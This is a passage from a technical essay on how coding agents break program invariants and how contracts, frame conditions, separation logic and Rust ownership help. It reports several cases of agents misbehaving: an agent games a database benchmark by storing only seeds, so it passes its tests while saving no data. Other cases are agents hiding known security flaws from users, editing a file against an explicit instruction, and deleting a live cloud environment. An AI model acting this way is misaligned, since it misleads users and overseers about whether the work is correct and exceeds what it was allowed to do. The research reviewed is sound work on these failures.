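*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang et al., 2026) tested more directly whether an agent's earlier edits cause its later failures. The study used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from their own. The task, agent and tests stayed the same, so the difference in results measures the effect of the earlier edits. Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when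 they built on their own work. The gap grew to 14.0 points when success also required every earlier test to pass.

Most of that gap came from faults that were already in the code. Two-thirds of the repositories that agents had edited failed at least one earlier test before the new task began. Only 1.9% of attempts that started from such a repository ended with all the tests passing. When the inherited code passed every earlier test and the next task still needed doing, agents did about as well as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1).

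The two-thirds figure includes tests for changes that the agents never got right as well as tests for behaviour that they broke, so it is not a regression rate. The agents had no direct sign that anything was wrong because they couldn't see these tests.

Bounded context is also unlikely to be the main cause. The median repository had 1,744 lines of Python, or about 35,000 tokens at Google's rate. That fits easily in a current context window, so in most of these projects an agent could have read the whole program before editing it.

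### Security flaws copied from nearby code

A rule such as "check the length of an input before copying it into memory" applies everywhere a program handles input, and one omission breaks it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether agents copy such omissions from existing code.

Researchers created 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects. In each task, they removed code where the real project once had a memory-safety flaw and asked an agent to write it again from a short description. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the repository followed a safe or an unsafe pattern. The researchers then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the flaw.

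GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that withstood this input in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe, and in 42% when it was unsafe. All five models showed a gap, ranging from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaging 35.4. In a separate experiment with 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application next to finished applications that it didn't depend on. The gap between safe and unsafe neighbouring applications averaged 7.8 points, much smaller than when agents had to work with the surrounding code.

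Instructions changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. Telling agents to follow the repository's style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to 39 to 55 points. A warning against copying bugs, or a general reminder about security, left gaps of 11 to 32 points.

The researchers also asked agents about the flawed code they had just written. When asked whether it contained any bugs, three models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar unsafe code in 76.5% of cases. But when delivering the work, Claude Opus 5.5 had warned the user about the flaw in only 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never had.

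This study separates the possible causes better than the others. The researchers kept a task only if the repository contained the information needed to write the code safely, and when questioned, the agents could usually recognise the flaw. In most of these failures, therefore, the agent had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it. The formula for coherence debt would count that knowledge as covered. The researchers asked these questions only about flawed code, so the 69.9% doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about safe code, and a second look may be a less easy remedy than the figure suggests.

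### The database that stored no values

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told a conference about a coding agent that had made a database six times faster and passed every test, although the database had stopped storing data (Lorica, 2026, *One question I'd ask every team building agents*). The primary account is *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, by Stoica's group (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). It describes Jitskit, a system in which agents write a key-value store from scratch and repeatedly revise it to make it faster. A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a key and returns it on request.

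After about 12 rounds without progress, the store's speed on one benchmark jumped roughly sixfold. The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent had noticed this, so its new version stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the benchmark asked for it. In the paper's example specification, 250 million values of 100 bytes take up 25 GB, but the program may use only 8 GB of memory. The seeds take up 4 GB, so the program no longer needs to read values from disk.

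The agent broke the invariant that, for every key *k* and every value *v*, once a user stores *v* under *k*, reading *k* returns *v* until someone overwrites or deletes it. The tests checked that reads returned the last value written, but only with values that the benchmark had generated, and for those values they did. An arbitrary 100-byte value contains 800 bits of information and a 16-byte seed only 128, so the store could not have reproduced most values that a real user might save.

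This failure is more basic than a loss of durability, the guarantee that stored data survives a crash. The program could also have passed a restart test if it had written its seeds to disk, because it could then have recalculated the benchmark's values. Liu and colleagues recommend adding randomness that the program cannot reconstruct to the test values, and testing how the program behaves after a restart and when memory is short.

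In a later paper, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two gaps and argue that closing one would not have closed the other. The requirements did not require the store to keep the values users supply, and the benchmark's predictable values did not resemble real data. The first gap is debatable, because the example specification in the original paper already requires a read to return the last value written. No store can do that for arbitrary values without keeping them in some form. On this reading, the requirement was adequate and the test data was too narrow.

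The agent wrote the program itself and found the shortcut by learning more about its surroundings, so a larger context window would not have prevented it. A human reviewer caught the problem when he or she became suspicious of the sudden gain and found a random-number generator in the code that reads values. The researchers also ran Claude Code on the same specifications without Jitskit's additional checks, and it found other shortcuts. In one run it truncated values to a fixed length, and in another it postponed some of the work until after the timed part of the test.

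### Field reports and the missing human baseline

Users report that agents also break important rules in everyday work. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, screened 16,586 issues filed about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of these as high or critical, and 170 involved data loss. In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service without modifying anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, even though the instruction was in its prompt. It also imported a library without checking that the hosting platform supported it, and the service crashed. People don't file issues about edits that go well, so these counts don't measure how often agents fail.

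*Five months treating bugs like patients* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) reports a much better experience at the database company Cockroach Labs. Its agents worked through several stages of planning and review and processed over a million lines of code in five months, and the company later undid only seven changes. Seven is a lower bound on the number of faulty changes, because other mistakes may have gone unnoticed or been fixed without undoing the whole change.

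How often human developers would break the same invariants is unknown. *CrossSWE*, *SWE-CI* and the study by Pan and colleagues all use developers' code as the correct answer, so the developers automatically pass. Sun and colleagues instead chose places where the original project had a flaw, so the original code always fails. To compare agents with people, researchers would have to give developers the same descriptions and a similar amount of time, then run the same hidden tests on their work.

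## Contracts between functions and modules

Many of the failures in real repositories began when an agent changed one function without considering what other code relied on. A contract records that information next to the function by stating what callers must ensure before calling it, what they get in return, and what the function may change. If a tool checks the contracts, an agent or a reviewer can judge many edits by reading a small amount of text.

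### Hoare triples and the rule for calls

The logic behind contracts comes from Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Its basic notation is the Hoare triple, which programmers now write as {*P*} *C* {*Q*}. The triple means that if the precondition *P* is true before the code *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then the postcondition *Q* is true afterward. For example, {*x* > 0} *y* := *x* + 1 {*y* > 1} is a correct triple, where := assigns the value on the right to *y*. A triple does not guarantee that the code finishes, so a function that loops forever satisfies any postcondition.

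Hoare gave rules for combining triples. If {*P*} *C*₁ {*R*} and {*R*} *C*₂ {*Q*} are correct, so is {*P*} *C*₁; *C*₂ {*Q*}, because *C*₁ leaves the program in the kind of state that *C*₂ needs. Hoare also pointed out that once someone has proved a triple for a function, the proof of any program that calls the function can use that triple as a lemma. His formal rules of 1969 did not cover function calls, which he took up in *Procedures and Parameters*, a 1971 paper listed in UCSB's *Hoare's Axiomatic Semantics*.

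Meyer, Arkadova and Kogtenkov (2021), in *The concept of class invariant in object-oriented programming*, give the rule for calls in essentially this form:

```
{Pre(x)}   body of f   {Post(x)}
--------------------------------
{Pre(a)}      f(a)     {Post(a)}
```

If the triple above the line is correct for any input *x*, the triple below it is correct for the value *a* that a particular caller passes. Someone therefore has to prove only once that the body meets the contract. After that, anyone checking a call proves the precondition for the value passed and may assume the postcondition afterwards, without reading the body.

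*VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a C function that reverses a list by repeatedly calling `swap`. The contract of `swap` requires two positions in memory that the program may write to, and guarantees that their values change places and nothing else changes. To verify the reversing function, the verifier shows that the function passes valid positions to `swap`, then assumes that the values have changed places. A programmer could rewrite the body of `swap`, and the proof of the reversing function would still hold as long as the new body met the contract.

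*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) turned this logic into a method for designing software. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the function. Meyer also argued that a function should not check its own precondition, because redundant checks complicate the software and add places for errors.

This division of responsibility is useful to anyone who sees only part of a program. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of a function that reads four bytes from memory without checking that they exist. A model that sees only this function may report a bug or suggest adding a check. If the contract requires four readable bytes, the function is correct, and the remaining task is to check whether each caller supplies them.

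### How much an agent has to read

Take a function of 50 lines that calls six others, in a program of a million lines. The contract of `swap` takes three lines, but more complicated functions need longer ones, so allow ten lines each. To check an edit to the function's body, an agent needs:

- the body, at 50 lines
- the function's own contract, at 10 lines
- the contracts of the six functions it calls, at 60 lines

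That makes 120 lines, or 0.012% of the program. At Google's rate of about 20 tokens per line, they come to about 2,400 tokens. The number would be the same if the program had ten million lines.

Without contracts, the agent would have to read the six bodies, then the bodies of the functions they call, and so on. If every function had 50 lines and called six others, with no overlap, five levels of calls would include 9,331 functions and about 467,000 lines. Real functions share many of the functions they call, so the total would be lower, but it would still tend to grow with the program.

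Besides the 120 lines, the agent needs the definitions of any data types and invariants that the contracts mention. A proof usually also needs annotations inside the body, especially for loops. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that published verification projects often contain 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code. For this function, that would add 150 to 500 lines, which still fits easily in a context window.

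### The fee function with a contract

In the ledger, the contract of `charge_fee` has to require a state in which the invariant is true and guarantee another such state.

```python
# Invariant: balances["first"] + balances["second"] == cached_total

def charge_fee(name):
    # requires:   name is a customer, and the invariant is true
    # ensures:    balances[name] is 5 lower, and the invariant is true
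    # may modify: balances[name], cached_total
    balances[name] -= 5
```

Python ignores these comments, but a verifier for a language with contracts would turn them into statements to prove, known as proof obligations. Hoare's rule for assignments shows how. For a property to be true after *x* := *f*, the same property with *f* in place of *x* must be true beforehand. Write *a* and *b* for the balances and *T* for the total, and suppose that the first customer pays the fee. The function has to end with *a* + *b* = *T*, and it sets *a* to *a* − 5, so the verifier must prove:

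*a* + *b* = *T* ⟹ (*a* − 5) + *b* = *T*

Whenever the left-hand side is true, (*a* − 5) + *b* equals *T* − 5, so the right-hand side is false. With balances of 60 and 40 and a total of 100, the verifier would have to prove that 95 = 100. It needs only the function and its contract to reject the function. If the agent adds a line that subtracts 5 from the total, the right-hand side becomes (*a* − 5) + *b* = *T* − 5, which follows from the left-hand side, and the proof succeeds.

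The agent could instead have received the same sentence about the total in an instruction file, but that works only if the model follows it, and the studies of long sessions found that models often don't. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), which examines programs that call language models, draws a similar distinction between constraints that appear only in a prompt, which fail whenever the model makes a mistake, and constraints that code checks, which fail only if the check has a bug.

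But the agent wrote `charge_fee`, so it would probably have written the contract too. An agent that did not know about the total would have left out the invariant, and the faulty function would have met its contract. The invariant therefore has to be attached to the data, so that it applies to new functions automatically.

### Invariants of modules and objects

In many languages, a class is code that defines a type of object, which combines data with the functions that work on it. Meyer's 1992 article describes class invariants, which a programmer writes once for the whole class. Every newly created object must satisfy the invariant, and every function that outside code can call must preserve it. In effect, the language adds the invariant to the precondition and postcondition of each of these functions, including any added later. The same idea works for a module. If one module held both the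 balances and the total, with the invariant written at the top, a verifier would apply the invariant to `charge_fee` whatever the agent wrote in the function's own contract.

The invariant has to be true only when outside code can start a call. The corrected fee function breaks it between its two lines, when the balances sum to 95 and the total is still 100.

This causes trouble if the function calls other code at that point. Suppose `charge_fee` lowers the balance, sends the customer a notification, and then lowers the total. The notification code calls back into the ledger module for a statement of the accounts. The statement function assumes the invariant holds, finds 95 and 100, and produces a wrong statement. Checking each function by itself reveals nothing wrong, because `charge_fee` restores the invariant before it returns.

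Barnett, DeLine and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of object-oriented programs with invariants*, explain why this reasoning fails. The function assumes the invariant is true when it starts, but no caller has to prove it. In their example, an object stores two numbers with the invariant 0 ≤ *x* < *y*. One function adds 3 to *x*, calls some other code, and then multiplies *y* by 4. If *x* starts at 0 and *y* at 1, they are 3 and 1 during the call, which breaks the invariant. If the other code calls the function again, it starts in a state its author assumed was impossible. Meyer, Arkadova and Kogtenkov attribute the 2016 theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, to a callback that ran while an invariant was broken.

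Meyer and colleagues propose that an object should satisfy its own invariant before it calls another object. In the ledger, this means sending the notification after the total has changed. Barnett and colleagues instead give each object a flag, used only for verification, that is either valid or invalid. Code may change an object's data only while the flag is invalid, and it can set the flag back to valid only where the verifier can prove the invariant. Any function that relies on the invariant has a precondition that the object is valid. The statement function would have this precondition, so the verifier would reject a notification sent before the total changes. Callers need to know only whether the object is valid, so they don't have to read the invariant.

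These rules are simplest to apply when an invariant depends on a single object's data. Meyer and colleagues show how an invariant that involves more than one object can break. In their example, each object represents a person, and the invariant is that a person's spouse is married to that person. Alice marries Bob, divorces him, and marries Charles. The divorce function clears Alice's record but not Bob's, so Bob's record still names Alice, while hers now names Charles. This breaks Bob's invariant, even though the program performed no operation on Bob and every function satisfied its contract.

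The original ledger has the same structure, with the balances in `accounts` and the total in `report`. Assigning an invariant to `report` does not by itself prevent code in `accounts` from breaking it. Meyer and colleagues offer a general solution to this problem but acknowledge that it is harder to build into a tool that checks one module at a time.

### Changing a contract without breaking callers

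An edit that keeps a function's contract can't invalidate the proofs of its callers. An edit that changes the contract might, but there is a rule for telling when it doesn't. Write *P* for the precondition, *Q* for the postcondition and *M* for the set of things the function may modify. Existing callers remain correct if:

- *P*(old) ⟹ *P*(new), so the function accepts everything it accepted before
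- *Q*(new) ⟹ *Q*(old), so callers still get everything they relied on
- *M*(new) ⊆ *M*(old), so the function doesn't modify anything new

A new contract that meets these conditions refines the old one. The old precondition has already been proved at every call, and it implies the new one. The function then guarantees the new postcondition, which implies the old one. So nobody has to look at the callers, but the function's body needs a new proof if the contract became more demanding.

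Suppose `transfer` requires an amount greater than zero and no larger than the source balance. Allowing transfers of zero is safe, as long as the postcondition stays the same, because every call that was valid before is still valid. Limiting transfers to 50 is unsafe because a caller that moves 60 from the first customer could be proved correct under the old contract, and that proof now fails.

Liskov and Wing apply the same conditions to types in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994). Their principle is that a program that works with objects of one type should also work with objects of a subtype. For example, a stack can safely replace a bag because the bag's contract allows it to return any item it holds, and a stack always returns the most recent one. A 32-bit integer cannot safely replace a 64-bit integer because some operations that callers expect to succeed would fail. In *Behavioral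 Subtyping, Specification Inheritance, And Modular Reasoning* (2015), Leavens and Naumann proved for a Java-like language that this kind of subtyping is necessary and sufficient for callers to reason from the original type's specification alone.

Checking old functions one by one is not enough when an edit adds a new function. The fee function leaves the contract of `transfer` unchanged, so it violates none of the three conditions. Liskov and Wing address this with history properties, which compare earlier and later states, such as the property that a bag's maximum size never changes. In the original `accounts` module, the sum of the balances never changed, and `report` relied on this. In one of their two definitions, the designer must write such properties into the specification, callers may rely only on the written ones, and every new function must preserve them. If someone had written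 "the sum never changes" in the specification of `accounts`, a check would have rejected the fee function without using the code of `report`. To add fees, the agent would then have had to remove that property from the specification, and reviewers would have seen that they needed to recheck whatever relied on it.

Contracts that are more detailed than callers need make harmless edits look unsafe. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes et al., 2026) describes a function that shrinks a box but fails to reduce its height. The caller in the example uses only the width. If the contract covers only the width, a programmer can fix the height without affecting the caller's proof. If the contract also records the faulty height, the fix violates it.

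A change that does not refine a function's old contract can force changes to its callers' contracts. In an example from Lin and colleagues, `swap` needs valid memory positions, but the precondition of the reversing function that calls it doesn't guarantee them. The reversing function then has to require valid memory from its own callers, which may have to require it from theirs. The count of 120 lines therefore applies only to edits that keep or refine the contract.

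### Checking at run time or proving in advance

The same contract can support testing or proof. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) notes that a postcondition lets a verifier analyse the code mathematically and lets an automated tester judge the program's output for any input the tester generates. Meyer's language, Eiffel, can check contracts while the program runs. The programmer chooses how much to check, from nothing to every contract and invariant, and a violation raises an error.

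With run-time checks, the agent's own test would have caught the fee error. That test charged the first customer and expected a balance of 55, so it passed. If the program also checked the invariant whenever a function returned, it would compare 95 with 100 at the end of `charge_fee`, and the test would fail. The test's author would not need to know about the total. This helps when an agent writes both the code and the tests, because any test that runs the function also tests the invariant.

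However, run-time checks cover only what happens during a run. If the agent had updated the total for the first customer but not the second, the same test would pass. A proof would fail because it covers both customers. Run-time checks can also be slow. With a million customers, checking the ledger's invariant after every change means adding up a million balances each time, the work the cached total was meant to avoid. Teams can run such checks during testing and turn them off in live use, but then they don't protect live data.

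Proofs take more work to prepare. Tan writes that large verification projects often take years of expert work, which has largely restricted them to critical software such as compilers and cryptography. A proof also depends on its assumptions. In an example from Meyer's 1992 article, a caller checks that a queue has room and then adds an item. If another processor fills the queue between these two steps, the precondition is false by the time the function runs. The ordinary rule for calls doesn't account for this, so concurrent programs need a more elaborate logic.

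Some methods combine proof with testing. In *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts*, Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) prove that a small program is correct if the library it uses meets certain contracts, then only test the library against them. This avoids verifying a large library, but they acknowledge that it can accept an incorrect program if a false contract passes the tests.

Language models can also check code against contracts written in ordinary language. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) used a model to check programs written by coding agents, one function at a time. The programs had 11,000 to 143,000 lines, and their developers had already tested them. The system found 522 new bugs and confirmed them with tests that triggered them. In one example, a compiler failed to recognise the keyword `nullptr` because a function that filtered words by their first letter had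 left out *n*. The method is useful for finding bugs, but a model can misjudge a function, so passing its check is weaker evidence of correctness than a proof.

### Whether every contract must repeat the invariant

A sceptic could object that contracts only move the problem to whoever writes them. The verifier caught the fee error because the contract mentioned the total. If every function that might affect the total needs the invariant in its contract, the writer must already know the invariant and remember to include it each time. In a program with hundreds of invariants, the contracts could grow too long for a bounded view.

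If programmers copied the invariant into preconditions and postconditions, every caller would have to prove it before every call, which would often mean requiring it from its own callers. Meyer and colleagues call this the "Scandalous Obligation". With a module invariant, the programmer writes the invariant once, and the induction described earlier lets callers rely on it without proving it. If a module has five public functions that other code calls from a thousand places, the verifier must prove the invariant for the initial state and for each of the five functions, but not at any of the thousand calls.

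This answer depends on outside code being unable to change the data the invariant depends on. Where outside code can change some data, frame conditions help by identifying the functions that don't change the relevant data. A million-line program with 50 lines per function has 20,000 functions. If only 12 of them can change the balances or the total directly, the verifier has to prove that those 12 preserve the invariant. For the others, it only needs to know that they make any changes to this data through one of the 12 and never run while the invariant is broken.

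Someone still has to know the invariant. Agents can now write many contracts, and *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026) reports valid contracts for up to 85% of the functions it targeted in large C++ projects. But the original ledger's code doesn't show whether `cached_total` is a running total or yesterday's closing figure, so a tool that reads only the code could not reliably write that invariant.

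The rule that no password may appear in a log file is harder to confine. The logging function could have a precondition that its text contains no password. Each caller would then have to prove this about the text it passes, and for text that came from elsewhere, it would need a guarantee from the code that supplied it. Since nearly every part of the program writes to the log, the obligation would spread through most of the codebase.

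## Frame conditions and what an edit leaves unchanged

In the example of a program with 20,000 functions, the verifier could skip most of them because only 12 changed the ledger's data directly. That shortcut requires knowing what the other 19,988 functions leave unchanged, and a postcondition doesn't provide that information. The postcondition "the first customer's balance is 5 lower" is true after a function charges the fee, even if the function also erases the second customer's account.

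Researchers call this the frame problem. The name comes from artificial intelligence, where John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 while writing rules for reasoning about everyday actions. In one of their examples, a person looks up a phone number and then dials it. The rules covered what the person learns from the phone book, but didn't imply that the person still had a telephone afterwards. The researchers had to add that as a separate assumption, and they noted that *n* actions and *m* facts might need *mn* such assumptions.

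Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) examined the frame problem in software in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*. A program with 20,000 functions and 1,000 pieces of data could need 20 million statements to specify which data each function leaves unchanged. In *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, Meyer (2015) still counted framing among the most vexing open problems in verification.

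### Listing what may change

A frame condition lists what a function may change, and everything else stays the same by default. If each of the 20,000 functions changes three things, 60,000 entries replace the 20 million statements. Programmers write the list in a `modifies` or `assigns` clause, depending on the specification language.

The `swap` function that Lin and colleagues use as an example has the clause `assigns a[i], a[j]`. To reverse the list 1, 2, 3, 4, a program first swaps the outer pair, which gives 4, 2, 3, 1, and then the inner pair, which gives 4, 3, 2, 1. The second call's postcondition covers only the inner pair. Without the `assigns` clause, the verifier would have to allow for the second call changing the outer elements, so it could not prove that the list ends up reversed.

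Languages treat a missing frame clause differently. In ACSL, the specification language for C that Lin and colleagues use, a function without an `assigns` clause may change anything. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a method without a `modifies` clause may not change any existing object. Dafny's default is safer for an agent that forgets the clause, because the verifier then reports an error. Meyer's 2015 method needs no such clause because it infers the frame from the postcondition.

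### When an edit cannot affect an invariant

Frame conditions let a reviewer rule out most invariants as unaffected by an edit, without reading them. The argument uses two sets of memory locations, called footprints. *W* contains the locations that an edited function may write, including through the functions it calls, and *R* contains the locations that an invariant reads.

1. Every location outside *W* has the same value when the function ends as when it started.
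2. If *W* and *R* have no location in common, every location in *R* is outside *W* and keeps its value.
3. The invariant depends only on the values in *R*, so if it was true at the start, it is true at the end.

In symbols, if *W* ∩ *R* = ∅, the function preserves the invariant. In *A Logical Analysis of Framing for Specifications with Pure Method Calls*, Banerjee, Naumann and Nikouei (2018) call this idea obvious and familiar, but remarkably hard to formalise for programs that create and change objects as they run.

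The ledger's invariant reads both balances and the cached total.

| Function | What it writes | Overlap with the invariant | What a checker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `change_email` | an email address | none | nothing |
| `transfer` | two balances | both balances | prove the invariant, which succeeds |
| `charge_fee` | one balance | that balance | prove the invariant, which fails |

An overlap doesn't mean that a function breaks the invariant, as `transfer` shows. It means that someone has to check.

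The lemma covers only what the edited function does when it runs. The shared rounding function from the earlier example writes nothing, so its footprint is disjoint from every invariant's, yet a change to it can still unbalance `transfer`. An agent can skip rechecking the invariant for the whole program only if the edit also keeps or refines the function's contract.

### A fee function that may change only the balance

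Suppose the contract of `charge_fee` requires it to preserve the invariant but allows it to modify only the customer's balance. The function must lower that balance by 5 and may not change the other balance or the total, so a ledger that added up before the call cannot add up afterwards. No function that finishes can meet this contract. The agent has to add `cached_total` to the frame or find another design, such as paying the fee into an account that the total also includes. A request to widen a frame is therefore useful to a reviewer.

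Without a written invariant, the faulty function would still pass, and its frame condition would correctly record that the total doesn't change.

### Two names for one location

The lemma compares memory locations, but programmers write clauses using names, and two names can refer to the same location, which is called aliasing. Suppose someone wants to save yesterday's balances and writes `snapshot = balances`. In Python, this creates a second name for the same data, not a copy. If `charge_fee` may modify `balances[name]`, a checker that compares names will wrongly report that `snapshot` stays the same. The first customer's entry drops to 55 under both names.

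*AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) shows how aliasing can produce a wrong result even after a successful proof. Its example is a C function that adds the first two numbers in an array and stores the sum at an address the caller supplies. The function copies the first number to that address and then adds the second. For an array containing 3 and 5, the result should be 8. But if the caller supplies the address of the second number, the first step replaces the 5 with a 3, and the result is 6.

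Preguss, an earlier tool that uses a language model to write contracts, listed the output address as the only thing the function may modify. A verifier fully proved this contract. That restriction holds even for the bad call, which changes nothing else. But the contract lacks a precondition that the array and the output address don't overlap. The proof can only have succeeded because the postcondition didn't require the correct sum. If it had, the verifier would have rejected the function until someone added the precondition.

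Writing such preconditions by hand becomes impractical as names multiply, since ten names form 45 pairs that might overlap and a hundred form 4,950. Aliasing also weakens information hiding, because it is hard to know whether any outside code has a pointer into a module's internal data (O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds, 2009). If a ledger module keeps its balances in a private dictionary but one of its functions returns that dictionary, any caller can change a balance without going through the module.

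### Separation logic and the frame rule

Separation logic has a notation for stating that two parts of memory do not overlap. Reynolds (2002) describes its early development in *Separation Logic*. The formula *x* ↦ 60 means that the memory location *x* holds 60. The separating conjunction *P* \* *Q* means that memory splits into two parts that share no locations, with *P* true of one part and *Q* true of the other. So *x* ↦ 60 \* *y* ↦ 40 implies that *x* and *y* are different locations.

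Reynolds uses the example of reversing a linked list, in which each item contains the address of the next. In ordinary logic, the proof needs an extra formula saying that the part already reversed doesn't overlap with the part still to be reversed. If the program should leave another list unchanged, the proof needs a further formula saying that this list is separate from both parts. In separation logic, the programmer only has to write \* between the lists.

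The frame rule then extends a proof about a small part of memory to a larger part:

```
    {P} C {Q}
-----------------
{P * R} C {Q * R}
```

Here *R* is any fact about the rest of memory. The rule has a side condition that *C* must not modify any variable that *R* mentions. If *C* lowers the first balance from 60 to 55, for example, the rule gives:

{first ↦ 60 \* second ↦ 40} *C* {first ↦ 55 \* second ↦ 40}

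The rule is sound because triples in separation logic are stricter than Hoare's. A triple is incorrect if *C*, started with only the memory *P* describes, ever tries to use a location outside it. So if a triple is correct, *C* uses only that memory and any new memory it allocates, and \* ensures that *R* describes separate memory. The side condition is needed because \* separates memory locations but not the program's variables. If *C* assigned another address to `second`, "second ↦ 40" could become false even though the memory at the old address hadn't changed.

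Hoare logic has a similar rule that uses an ordinary "and". Reynolds calls this rule vital for scalability, but it fails when two names can refer to the same location. If *x* and *y* both refer to a location that holds 60, code that sets *x* to 55 also changes *y*, but the rule would let us conclude that *y* still holds 60.

For the faulty fee function, take *R* to be second ↦ 40 \* total ↦ 100. The frame rule then proves that the balances end at 55 and 40 and the total at 100. This correctly describes what the program does, and it shows that the invariant is false.

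*Software Specification*, a set of course notes, calls this style local reasoning, because a specification covers only the memory that the code uses. The specifications can still be long. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) show a function that adds an item to the end of a linked list, whose 16 lines of code need 34 lines of specification for VeriFast, a verifier based on separation logic. The definition of a list is recursive, and the programmer has to tell the verifier when to expand it and when to fold it again. According to the encyclopedia article *Separation logic*, proofs are simple for lists and trees but harder for graphs, because many items can point to the same one and the structure doesn't divide neatly into separate parts.

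### Dynamic frames

Dynamic frames keep ordinary logic and make the footprint a value that specifications can refer to. A programmer stores the footprint in ghost state, variables that exist only for specification and proof. Banerjee and colleagues, who trace the approach to Kassios, illustrate it with two cells, *c* and *d*, that each store a number. A program sets *c* to 5 and then *d* to 6, and the verifier must show that *c* still holds 5.

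1. Each cell has a ghost variable, `foot`, that contains the set of objects storing its data.
2. The function that reads a cell may read only objects in that cell's `foot`, and the function that sets a cell may change only objects in its `foot`.
3. An invariant requires different cells to have disjoint sets.
4. Setting *d* therefore changes nothing that reading *c* depends on, and *c* still holds 5.

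How a cell stores its number is hidden from the caller, so the caller's proof would still hold if the cell's author replaced a single integer with a list of arrays to allow very large numbers.

The sets can also change while the program runs. If a function adds a third account to the ledger, it also adds the new balance to the ledger's `foot`, so contracts that refer to `foot` cover the new balance without an edit. But every function that adds or moves objects must update the sets and must be proved to keep them disjoint. The technique is also hard to implement correctly. Banerjee and colleagues note that the intricacies of memory structure, framing and function calls in specifications have led to soundness bugs in verifiers, which can make a verifier accept an incorrect program.

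### Ownership in Rust

Ownership types let a compiler check much of what an edit leaves unchanged. In Rust, every value has one owner, and other code borrows the value through references. At any moment, a value can have either several references that only read it or one reference that can change it. The compiler rejects code that breaks this rule.

```rust
struct Ledger { first: i64, second: i64, total: i64 }

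fn charge_fee(balance: &mut i64) {
    *balance -= 5;
}
```

The type `&mut i64` gives the function exclusive permission to change one integer. When a caller passes it `ledger.first`, the function cannot access `ledger.total`. The function's signature therefore works as a frame condition, which the compiler checks on every build. It also shows that the function cannot restore the total, so a correct version would have to borrow the whole ledger.

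Rust would also reject the call that produced 6 instead of 8, because it needs two references to the array at the same time, one to read it and one to change it. Verus, a verifier for Rust, builds on these guarantees, so programmers don't have to prove separately that ordinary references don't overlap. Tan reports that Microsoft and Amazon use Verus in industrial work.

The rule is too strict for some programs, such as those with graphs whose parts point to one another. Rust therefore has types, such as `RefCell`, that allow changes through a shared reference and check the rule while the program runs. In code that uses these types, a function that receives a read-only reference may still change data. Programmers can also bypass some of the compiler's checks in blocks marked `unsafe`. To verify such code, Verus uses ghost permissions that functions must pass to one another, which brings back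 some of the work of separation logic. A later abstract by Reynolds, also titled *Separation Logic*, describes a similar extension of that logic from access to storage to ownership and permissions. None of this helps an agent that works on an existing Python or Java codebase, where the compiler enforces no such rule.

### Callbacks, threads and effects outside memory

All three approaches become harder to use when a function calls code its author doesn't know. In the earlier example, `charge_fee` sent a notification before it updated the total. If any module can supply the notification code, the author of `charge_fee` can't list what that code may write. A frame that allows every write is useless, so the notification's contract has to forbid writes to the ledger's data, and every module that supplies a notification must follow it.

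A frame condition that compares only the start and end of a call also misses what a callback reads in between. While `charge_fee` has the only usable reference to the ledger, Rust prevents the notification code from using another one. But `charge_fee` could still explicitly pass the half-updated ledger to the notification code, and the program would compile.

Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, cause a similar problem because the lemma assumes that only the edited function writes to memory while it runs. O'Hearn (2019) describes concurrent separation logic, a way to reason separately about threads that share memory. Shared data typically belongs to a lock with its own invariant, which a thread may assume when it acquires the lock and must restore before releasing it. For the ledger, one lock has to protect both the balances and the total. With two locks, the program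 would still compile in Rust, but another thread could read balances of 55 and 40 and a total of 100.

These methods describe a program's memory, which doesn't include files, databases or remote services. In many programs, a database update is a function call that sends a string to another program. Two different strings can change the same row, and two file paths can lead to the same file, so aliasing is possible again and no compiler can detect it. A programmer can add a ghost variable for the database and list it in frame conditions, but another program can change the real database without changing the ghost variable. For the rule about passwords, the log would be in the footprint of every function that writes to it, so the lemma would rule out few functions.

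According to Tan, in late 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro tried to fix a routine problem by deleting and recreating a live cloud environment, and a cost-tracking service was down for 13 hours. Frame conditions on a program's variables don't cover an action like this, but limits on the agent's access to the live system could have prevented it.

### How well models write frame conditions

Zhou and colleagues tested frame conditions for 84 C functions from nine real programs, including parts of an embedded operating system and a parser for security certificates. They counted a frame as error-free only if its `assigns` clauses were complete, the verifier proved that the function wrote only to the locations listed, and the clauses gave the correct inputs for each written value.

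| Method | Functions with an error-free frame |
|---|---|
| Preguss | 28 of 84 |
| A language model revising its contracts with verifier feedback | 53 of 84 |
| AutoFraming | 78 of 84 |

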